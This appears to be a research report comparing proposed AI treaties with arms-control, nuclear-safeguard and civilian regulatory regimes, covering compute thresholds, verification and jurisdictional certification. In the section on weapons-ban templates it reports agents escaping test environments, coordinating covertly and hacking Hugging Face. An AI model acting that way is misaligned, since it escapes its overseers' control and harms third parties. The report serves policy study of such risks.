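An AI inspectorate would also have difficulty matching company pay. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW already loses experienced staff because it limits their service to seven years. An AI inspectorate would not need the people who design the best models, since testing a model takes different skills from building one, but it would still compete with companies for testers.

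The third mismatch is speed. The OPCW's procedures from 1997 largely still work because chemical weapons have not fundamentally changed, while AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. After Salisbury, governments took about twenty months just to agree to add the Novichoks to a schedule. The delay had little legal effect because the general-purpose criterion already covered them. An AI treaty that relied on numerical thresholds alone would not have that protection, so negotiators would do well to put a broad prohibition in the treaty and the numbers in an annex that a technical body can change.

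### How governments have cheated

The Biological Weapons Convention has the broad prohibition but no inspectorate. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues described a three-person support office that helped governments exchange annual reports about their laboratories and disease outbreaks. Governments began studying ways to verify compliance in 1991 and then negotiated a draft protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001. According to Wasil and colleagues, it did so because American officials worried about companies' proprietary information and thought a cheat could still hide significant work "in legitimately undeclared facilities". Shaw and colleagues report that the convention still lacked effective verification in mid-2026.

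Meeting one of the two American objections would make the other worse, because inspections thorough enough to catch a cheat would expose more secrets. AI companies would also object to exposing their secrets, probably with more reason. A chemical plant's equipment reveals some of its business, but an inspector with a copy of a model's weights would have the whole product.

Wasil and colleagues also describe cases of non-compliance from each regime they studied. The worst was Biopreparat, a Soviet programme with over 50,000 employees that produced anthrax and smallpox as weapons from 1973 to 1991. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that held the official copies of the Biological Weapons Convention. Western intelligence learned the programme's scope only after Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. An exiled opposition group, not the inspectors, revealed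 Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. Sanctions followed, then a deal in 2015, which the United States left in 2018.

In other cases the facts were known and enforcement failed. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights and other privileges in 2021, but Russian vetoes in the Security Council prevented anything stronger. The authorities that took over after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024 have let inspectors back in. The United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. The OPCW said in 2024 that the evidence was "insufficiently substantiated", although it later found tear gas in samples from Ukrainian trenches. Russia had already lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council.

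Russia also stopped inspections under New START, its treaty with the United States limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and suspended its participation in February 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Governments coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which makes decisions by consensus, so Russia has been able to block updates to the arrangement's control lists.

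Having inspectors is clearly better than having none, as Wasil and colleagues conclude. But defectors and exiles uncovered two of the largest violations, which suggests that an AI treaty should protect people who report their employers. Reporting would be easier than it was in the Soviet Union, because an engineer at a private company can resign and hire a lawyer. Enforcement is harder to fix. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that governments tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally. They propose automatic inspections when monitoring of computing power shows something unusual, so that no government has to make the accusation.

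### Does the campaigners' template fit?

In 2020, the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against landmines and blinding lasers, and concluded that the newer campaign was following a model that suited it badly. Landmines and blinding lasers each cause a characteristic injury that campaigners could photograph or easily make people imagine, but autonomous weapons cause the same kinds of wounds as other weapons.

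Mines and lasers are also recognisable types of weapon, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to nearly any weapon and switch on or off, so it is hard to define what a ban would cover. The legal argument against autonomous weapons was weaker too. Landmine campaigners based their ban on the rule about distinguishing civilians from combatants, which a mine can never learn to do. Software might learn to do it, so the argument that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate could stop applying as the weapons improve. Rosert and Sauer added that the phrase "killer robots" won publicity but made the problem sound like science fiction, and talk of future weapons had already delayed the laser ban in the 1970s.

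Rosert and Sauer recommended that campaigners argue from human dignity, call for a positive duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a category of weapons, and press for majority voting in Geneva. The campaign had already begun to move towards the positive duty. Many more governments now support the campaign than the 30 that Rosert and Sauer counted, but decisions in Geneva still require consensus, and the 2026 review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

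Civilian AI fits the weapons-ban template less well in most respects. A general-purpose model is not a weapon, its users want it, and the gravest harms campaigners warn about, such as an engineered pandemic, have not happened. A health ministry can point to grateful patients if it is asked to justify its chatbot, as defence ministries had to justify their mines.

Weapons bans are a better model for a few AI red lines. Sexual images of children are recognisable, they have victims, and no government defends them. Loss of control has also become less hypothetical. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the UN's scientific panel described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July 2026, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Nobody was physically injured, but campaigners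 can now cite a real incident instead of films.

### The advocates' reply

Some critics think comparing AI prohibitions to weapons bans is dangerous. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the fact that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China invest so much in it. The history of weapons bans gives this objection some support, because governments tend to ban weapons they can do without. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 partly because officials thought they had little military value, and landmine campaigners worked hard to show that mines rarely decide wars.

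The best answer is that a well-chosen red line also prohibits something governments can do without. A state does not become more powerful by owning a system it cannot shut down, or one that copies itself onto other people's computers. The problem of legitimate uses, which complicates bans on drugs and toxins, mostly disappears because no ordinary user needs the prohibited behaviour and the developer can test for it before release. On this view, the campaign's strongest precedent is the protocol on blinding laser weapons, in which governments gave up a narrow, repellent type of weapon early and kept their other military lasers.

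Advocates can also answer the objection about enforcement. They propose combining a treaty with national licensing laws and an international verification body, so a company would face its national regulator even if the Security Council did nothing. They can also start work before a treaty exists. Shaw and colleagues, who favour restraint before a technology takes a form that is hard to control, helped to organise a meeting of more than 100 experts at Asilomar, California, in April 2026, where AI companies and weapons specialists discussed principles for nuclear and biological risks. The OPCW has begun listing the ways AI could help someone misuse chemistry, and its list could supply the technical detail for one red line.

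This reply is convincing for loss of control but much less so for cyberattacks, where armies want the capability. The campaign's example for cyberattacks would prohibit only the "uncontrolled release" of such agents, so governments could still build and use them. The reply also doesn't make the United States more willing to join, and U.S. participation is critical to any ban on dangerous frontier models.

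The effect of even a narrow red line depends on its exact wording. One of the campaign's examples prohibits systems that can significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". That wording would not stop a company from telling its models to help design their successors, because the company would have authorised it. A year after the launch, the organisers made a broader request in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. Its headline demand makes no exception for self-improvement that a company has authorised.

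## Can nuclear safeguards be copied for computing power?

Many proposals for governing AI borrow from the nuclear treaties, whose inspectors count plutonium and uranium. The main reason is that inspectors could similarly count the chips used to train a model, while no instrument can measure how much weapons knowledge the model contains. This approach works only if dangerous models need enough computing power for inspectors to notice.

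### The Baruch Plan

The first proposals for controlling nuclear technology went much further than inspection. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written by American officials and scientists in early 1946, concluded that inspections alone could not keep countries from building bombs, because the mines and plants that supply reactors can also supply weapons. It proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, so inspectors would not have to judge a country's intentions.

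Bernard Baruch, representing the United States, presented a version of this plan to the UN in June 1946, adding punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy the bombs first. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it had no chance in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

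In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University collects several explanations for the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame the start of the Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues think Moscow saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent, and conclude that rivals won't regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. China would object to a freeze on large training runs for the same reason if American companies were ahead when it began.

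Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They concluded that the only multilateral approach with a strong record is non-proliferation combined with rules on use, which they call "NPT+". But they want governments to reconsider an international monopoly for AI because it would need less invasive monitoring, though it might erode national sovereignty. They think it is too soon to tell which approach is most feasible.

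### The non-proliferation bargain

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology under an international agency, which became the IAEA. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 then defined nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which only five countries had done. Every other country that joined had to renounce nuclear weapons in return for peaceful nuclear technology.

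Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. The treaty did not stop the spread entirely, since India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined, left and then tested a weapon.

Sharing nuclear technology for peaceful use also carried a risk. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. Exporting countries responded by setting up the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export controls.

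### Counting plutonium

Nuclear safeguards resemble bookkeeping. A plant operator declares what it holds, and IAEA inspectors check the records, measure samples, seal containers and install cameras. At the end of each period they work out the material unaccounted for:

(opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

Suppose a plant starts with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg. It should have 190 kg left. If inspectors measure 187 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

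To judge whether a discrepancy matters, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. For plutonium it is 8 kg, which allows for losses in manufacture (the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg). The agency aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month.

Accounting has limits even for plutonium. A large reprocessing plant may handle 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a 1 per cent measurement error would come to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. This is partly why the agency also relies on seals and cameras. Accounting covers only what a country has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. In 1997 the agency drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but only in countries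 that accept it.

### What researchers use the analogy for

Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that uses nuclear history, strategy or institutions to make recommendations about AI. Hatz excluded works that mention the analogy without examining a nuclear case, and those that only propose extending existing law to AI weapons, then sorted the remaining 43 into four problem areas.

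- **The early years of a technology.** One historical study examines the physicist Leó Szilárd, who tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret before the bomb existed, with limited success.
- **International security.** Hendrycks and colleagues adapt nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power holds back from seeking dominance through superintelligence because rivals could sabotage its data centres.
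- **International institutions and agreements.** Much of this work discusses the IAEA, usually with reservations.
- **Domestic safety.** This newer work looks to reactor regulation for ideas about incident reports, liability and proof of safety.

Hatz mainly concludes that the comparison can help even though AI and nuclear weapons are so different. Researchers can draw on it for concepts to describe rivalry between states and for examples of what is unlikely to work, such as the Baruch Plan. It also makes radical proposals easier to discuss, because Niels Bohr and other serious people once proposed giving up national control of the bomb.

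This seems right, but it is a reason to study nuclear history rather than to copy nuclear institutions. None of the three uses requires AI to resemble plutonium closely. An inspection agency does require a resemblance in one respect, because the amount its inspectors look for has to remain equally significant from one year to the next.

### Chips in place of uranium

Cullen O'Keefe's proposal "Chips for Peace" (2024) takes its name and structure from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. As Hatz describes it, participating countries would commit to regulating their own frontier AI, sharing its benefits widely, and restricting the supply of essential inputs, mainly chips, to countries that stay out. These restrictions would give countries a reason to join.

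Probably only about three factories make the main AI processors, according to Scher (2025) in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk based on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This makes chips a sensible thing to control, because an agency could count them as they leave the factory. Finding them afterwards is harder than finding uranium, because chips aren't radioactive. IAEA inspectors can also wipe a surface and detect particles from enrichment that took place long before, but a forbidden training run leaves no such residue on a chip.

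Nuclear suppliers can also provide fuel that is unusable in a bomb without much more enrichment, since most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235 and weapons use about 90 per cent. Chip suppliers lack this advantage because the same chip, such as Nvidia's commonly used H100, can be used to answer customers' questions one day and to help train a new model the next.

Engineers might be able to create a similar gap. Scher explains that chips training a large model together must exchange updates constantly, whereas chips running a finished model need to communicate much less. Slow connections between small groups of chips would let a data centre serve customers but make large training runs very inefficient. This would be roughly equivalent to low-enriched fuel. Scher acknowledges that it could fail if developers get better at training over slow connections.

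### A treaty made from borrowed clauses

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is the most detailed attempt to apply norms from other treaties to AI. It would prohibit artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Its drafters, who describe themselves as not well versed in international law, list the precedents for each article. Several clauses come from the Chemical Weapons Convention and its inspectorate, the OPCW.

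| Clause in the draft | Main precedent | What the drafters changed |
|---|---|---|
| A conference of members, an executive council and a technical secretariat | OPCW | The director-general could change technical limits alone for 30 days in urgent cases |
| No supply to outsiders | Non-Proliferation Treaty and Chemical Weapons Convention | Covers commercial chips and the machines that make them |
| Constant monitoring of declared sites | IAEA cameras, sensors and seals | Inspectors would check what the chips are computing |
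| Challenge inspections | Chemical Weapons Convention | The council would have to approve each one by majority |
| Withdrawal to protect "supreme interests" | Non-Proliferation Treaty and Chemical Weapons Convention | A year's notice, and the country must surrender or disable its chip clusters |

The draft is weaker than its source on challenge inspections, because a suspected country with enough allies on the council could block one. At the OPCW, blocking an inspection takes a three-quarters vote. The draft would also give five of the fifteen council seats to the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The IAEA's statute, by contrast, reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. An AI version of that rule would probably favour countries that make chips or chip-making machines, such as South Korea and the Netherlands, over Russia.

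Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA still inspects its nuclear facilities under an agreement that also involves the United States. This is a useful precedent, because an AI agency could inspect Taiwan's chip factories under a similar agreement.

The draft would restrict research much more than any of these treaties. It would limit work that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train, and inspectors could monitor the jobs and whereabouts of people who used to do such work. The drafters cite American secrecy law, under which some nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, and a post-Soviet programme that found weapons scientists peaceful work. Neither is a close match, because the secrecy rule is national and the scientists' programme worked by offering jobs. The Supreme Court has also never decided whether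 the secrecy rule is constitutional. Scher calls verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

The draft would also allow any member to take "protective actions", including military strikes on data centres, to stop another country from building superintelligence. Other members would agree not to treat such a strike as aggression. The draft cites the American and Israeli strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but those don't show that such strikes are legal. The UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack on any ordinary reading. The Charter also overrides other treaties when they conflict, and a country outside the treaty would not have agreed to its terms. In 1946 Baruch wanted punishments that no country could veto, and this was one of the terms Moscow refused.

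### Sixteen chips and a moving threshold

Lawmakers already use compute thresholds. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10<sup>26</sup>. Most treaty proposals set lower limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists limits of 10<sup>21</sup>, 10<sup>23</sup>, 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Nobody can derive the right number from physics, so drafters choose one by looking at existing models.

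The If Anyone Builds It draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, require advance reports for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. It would also place any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s under international monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many. The drafters think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with about 10,000 chips, but finding groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

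One H100 chip can do about 990 trillion operations a second, so sixteen can do about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> in a year. At that rate they would need two years to reach the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> and 200 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. Sixteen secret chips therefore look harmless, as 100 grams of plutonium would.

But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale using their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that

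C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations in its training, k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. From three families of Meta's Llama models they estimated k at 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. If C stays the same while b rises by that much, the compute required falls by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six a year.

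The next table shows how long sixteen H100s would need to match a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today. The threefold rate is an older estimate cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Today | After two years of progress | After four years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 years | 200 years | 200 years |
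| Threefold | 200 years | 22 years | 2.5 years |
| Sixfold | 200 years | 5.6 years | 8 weeks |

The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has fallen much more slowly than the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance. Better bomb designs need less plutonium, and critics in the 1990s wanted the IAEA to cut its 8 kg figure to about 1 kg. That would have been an eightfold reduction after half a century of weapons design, whereas the central estimate for AI is a sixfold reduction every year.

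The table probably overstates the danger from very small clusters. Ho and colleagues give a wide range for the yearly gain, 1 to 50, and assume it is the same at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a method gives a fourfold improvement at 10<sup>25</sup> operations but only a 1.1-fold improvement at 10<sup>20</sup>. Sixteen chips might therefore gain less than a big data centre. A cheat could still hide many small groups of chips in different buildings, although training across them would be slow.

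An agency could lower its limits as efficiency improves, and Scholefield and colleagues report one suggestion to review them every couple of months. But to offset two years of sixfold annual gains, a limit of sixteen chips would have to fall to less than half a chip. After four years, the limit would be roughly the computing power of a games console. Inspectors would then have to look for hardware found in millions of homes, which no nuclear inspector has to do. This is why the drafters also want to ban research on algorithms, even though that is the hardest part of their treaty to verify.

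### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than the usual threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A treaty that applied only above that threshold would not have covered them.

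IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> instead, and it expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most of its competitors. McCandlish also wants regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

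The disclosure alarmed some supporters of a treaty. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covered only "most" models, so the strongest ones could have used more than 10<sup>26</sup>, and guessed that matching them would still take at least that much. Nuclear accounting begins with a declaration, but AI companies usually keep their training figures secret, so outsiders can't settle the question.

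There may be better things to measure than operations. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a newly trained model predicts text. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In response, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). As algorithms improve, loss should keep its meaning better than a compute threshold, because it describes the model rather than the computing used to train it. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems, so two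 models with the same loss could have quite different abilities.

An inspector would need access to a model to measure its loss. Chips are easier to count from outside, which is why treaty proposals often focus on them.

### Accounting for a whole company

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a system closer to real nuclear bookkeeping, in which companies would log all the time their chips are in use and what they are used for, such as serving customers or developing new capabilities. The logs are meant to show whether a company has kept a promise to slow down. In the paper's example, a company that slows down would cut capabilities research from 66 per cent of its compute to 20 per cent.

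Dean and Larsen say that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent. In a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 6 per cent error would be 480 kg, enough for sixty bombs. The same error is tolerable for Dean and Larsen's purpose, because auditors could still tell 66 per cent from 20.

Accounting that missed 6 per cent of a company's chips would not be good enough to enforce a ban on particular training runs. If the company had 500,000 H100s, the missing 6 per cent would be 30,000 chips, which at full speed could complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under six weeks. An agreement to slow down can tolerate much looser accounting than a ban, so it may be more realistic to verify.

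### Can anyone check?

Mauricio Baker's 2023 study of nuclear arms control is the main source of optimism about verification. Baker argues that the problems of verifying an AI treaty could be reduced to a level that governments managed in the nuclear case, if inspectors focus on hardware and researchers develop the methods in advance. Governments would need ways to check what chips are doing without exposing company or military secrets, and a basic inspection system in place before a crisis so that they could strengthen it quickly.

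Muhammad Amir of Deakin University takes a gloomier view in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (Australian Institute of International Affairs, July 2026). Amir thinks that nuclear arms control, with its red lines, declared thresholds and crisis channels, is the right model for governing AI, but that its means of enforcement won't carry over. A weapons programme needs rare materials and visible facilities, whereas the data, algorithms, compute and talent that AI needs are spread across the world economy. Amir also doubts that Washington would accept a pause it could not verify, or that Beijing would pause while American firms were ahead.

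Amir cites American controls on chip exports to China as evidence. Within a year of Washington tightening them, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. This shows that export controls do not fully prevent China from getting advanced chips, but making a phone chip falls far short of making the tens of thousands of AI chips that a large training run needs. Amir also says that nobody can inspect a model like a reactor, but Baker proposes inspecting the chips.

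The disagreement depends largely on how much hardware is involved. Baker was writing about AI development that takes thousands of specialised chips. Baker's optimism seems justified in that case, but it would not be if a few dozen chips were enough. Nobody knows when, or whether, that will be true of the most dangerous capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues are more pessimistic than Baker, arguing that some of the difficulties in verifying limits on advanced AI may have no technical solution.

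Amir recommends restraints that each country would want to keep whatever its rivals do, such as keeping a direct line open between major powers and requiring a person to authorise lethal force. The direct line is cheap and sensible. Requiring human authorisation is less obviously in every army's interest, because a commander who believes the enemy's machines react faster will be tempted to drop it.

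### Export controls without a bargain

The United States has leverage over finished models as well as chips. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. An October analysis on the legal site Lawfare calls the wider arrangement a licensing system in practice.

Amir treats the episode as more evidence that controls don't work, because Anthropic said that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability officials had flagged. But it also shows that a government can quickly stop a company from offering a model that runs on the company's own servers, without a nuclear-style inspectorate. The same order would have achieved much less against a model whose weights were already public.

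According to Amir, Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, so users in other countries lost them too. In a nuclear precedent, the United States stopped providing fuel for India's Tarapur power station after a 1978 American law made wider inspections a condition of supply, and France took over. Under a bargain like Chips for Peace, a country that gave up training its own large models would depend on chips and models from a few suppliers, mostly American, and would want a guarantee that they would keep coming. That guarantee would have to bind the Commerce Department, but the current administration has rejected binding international rules on AI.

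## Are civilian regimes a better source than weapons regimes?

Weapons treaties depend on inspectors and, when a country cheats, on a Security Council where five governments have vetoes. The regimes that govern aviation, shipping and money laundering rely mostly on the threat of lost business. If a country falls below the common standard, its airlines, ships or banks have a harder time doing business abroad. Several proposals for AI copy this arrangement. Others copy the environmental treaties, in which governments accept general duties and tighten them later.

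### Aviation: auditing the regulator

Under the Chicago Convention, each country licenses its own pilots, aircraft and airlines. Other countries must recognise licences that meet the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Article 38 requires a government that departs from a standard to notify ICAO of the difference. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) argues that this modest duty created a habit of compliance because governments could see how their peers behaved.

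Visibility probably matters less than what governments do with the information. ICAO audits how well states oversee aviation and publishes the results, but it doesn't ground airlines. In 2015 its auditors found serious gaps in Thailand's supervision of its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped approving new flights by Thai carriers, and that December American regulators downgraded Thailand's rating, which kept Thai airlines from opening routes to the United States. Thailand rebuilt its regulator and rechecked its airlines. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but American regulators didn't restore Thailand's rating until 2025.

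The weak point in the aviation regime is the home regulator. American officials let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and most other countries accepted the result. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the United States followed two days later, after most other countries. With AI, nearly every country would similarly depend on the regulators of one or two states.

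### Shipping and money laundering

Governments responded to shipowners who registered in lenient countries by inspecting ships in port. After the tanker Amoco Cadiz broke up off Brittany in 1978, fourteen European maritime authorities agreed to share the inspections. They can detain a foreign ship until its owner repairs it, ban repeat offenders, and publish a ranking of the countries where ships are registered. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, audits its member states but leaves enforcement to the ports.

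The main treaty on pollution from ships has a clause that is especially relevant to anyone drafting an AI treaty. It requires members to give ships from non-member countries "no more favourable treatment" than their own. A treaty cannot bind countries that haven't joined it, but members can enforce its rules in their own harbours, so ships from non-member countries have to comply if they want to unload there.

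The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, operates without a treaty. Its roughly 40 members write recommendations, and they and their regional partners evaluate more than 200 countries and territories. Those with weak controls go on a "grey list", and a few of the worst on a "black list". The grey list carries no formal penalty, but banks treat business with a listed country as riskier. Kida and Paetzold, in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of a country's economic output. While Pakistan was on the list, from 2018 to 2022, it passed a series of new laws and jailed the militant leader Hafiz Saeed for financing terrorism.

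FATF's lists have changed countries' laws more than their conduct. By FATF's count, 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations by 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but they scored much worse on whether the laws worked. FATF also applies pressure unevenly. Its evaluators found in 2016 that the United States did not comply with the recommendation on identifying the real owners of companies, but FATF never put the country on the grey list.

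### Jurisdictional certification for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scheme that combines these three models. It would cover all AI except what states build directly for military, intelligence and similar purposes, and would concentrate on the most capable general AI models.

1. Governments agree on minimum standards, starting with threats to public safety, where they disagree least.
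2. Each government writes the standards into national law. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, it licenses models trained with more than about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres have to turn away unlicensed firms and projects. Liability law penalises those who break the rules.
3. A new International AI Organization checks whether each state has passed these laws and can enforce them. As in aviation, it certifies the state and not the company. A small country without its own experts can ask the organisation to monitor its firms.
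4. Certified states refuse imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to sell those states chips.
5. In a stricter version, a state has to put these trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified at all.

The last step addresses a common problem with treaties, which is that each government hopes another will punish an offender because doing so can harm the country that does it. If the restrictions are already in every country's law, they apply unless somebody acts to remove them. Trager and colleagues say this has worked for some of the IMO's rules, but they concede that the arrangement would be harder to launch and could collapse if one large market left. They also cite a 2022 review by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects and that those tied to trade or finance did much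 better.

Another advantage of certifying states over nuclear-style inspection is that no foreigner would need to see model weights. An analysis from Chatham House argues that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to weights and training processes. Under jurisdictional certification, Chinese officials would inspect Chinese firms and American officials would inspect American ones. But each government would have to trust the other's regulator, a problem that international inspectors are meant to solve. Setting good standards also requires some knowledge of the newest methods. Trager and colleagues suggest handling this information as the IAEA handles national intelligence, by limiting access to a few staff and briefing the director privately, but they expect governments to withhold some of it anyway.

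Step 4 is the hardest to transfer to AI. Officials can stop a plane when it lands or a ship when it docks. But a customs officer can't tell whether a furniture company used an uncertified model to design a chair, and users can reach foreign models over the internet, bypassing customs entirely. Trager and colleagues point to the certification of sustainable timber, in which auditors trace wood through every owner from forest to shop. That might work for AI built into cars or medical devices, whose makers already keep such records, but it looks hopeless for AI used only to design or make a product.

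Market pressure may also fall on the wrong states. Thailand needed access to the American market far more than Americans needed Thai airlines. In AI, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to the UN's scientific panel. A middle-sized country that refused uncertified American models would mostly hurt its own companies. Certification would therefore put the most pressure on the states that matter least to the risk, unless the EU, Japan, India and others refused together. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers' interests diverge more in AI than in aviation.

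### What came of the proposal

Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to set milestones, with governments agreeing on the organisation's structure within six months. Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023 ended with a declaration and some voluntary testing arrangements, and governments have not founded the organisation since. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals based on compute are still at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. They depend on tools that do not yet exist in reliable form, such as meters on chips and cryptographic proof of what a training run involved. The licensing in step 2 needs similar tools, since regulators would have to check that a company trained its model on the hardware it declared.

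Governments have tried parts of the scheme separately. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, but it doesn't certify their home countries. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule that tied chip exports to the buyer's country and to security conditions, then withdrew it in May. *The Open-Weight Paradox* still treats the rule as a sign that Washington is willing to make market access conditional on verifiable compliance.

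Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips and minerals, had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the State Department's plan for a system to verify shipments, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. An export regime for AI would need a similar system. But Pax Silica is meant to secure supplies, and a country can belong to it without regulating its AI developers.

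### Why the ozone treaty worked and the climate treaty didn't

Environmental treaties offer a way to start before governments agree on the details. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments in general terms to protecting the ozone layer but required no cuts in the chemicals that damage it. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to roughly halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments kept tightening the protocol, every UN member joined, and they have phased out about 99 per cent of the substances it controls.

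The climate convention of 1992 has the same form. Its first protocol, agreed at Kyoto in 1997, set binding targets for industrial countries. The United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew. The Paris Agreement of 2015 let each country choose its own target. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* explains that this brought in more than 190 parties, who are legally bound to submit targets but not to meet them. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990.

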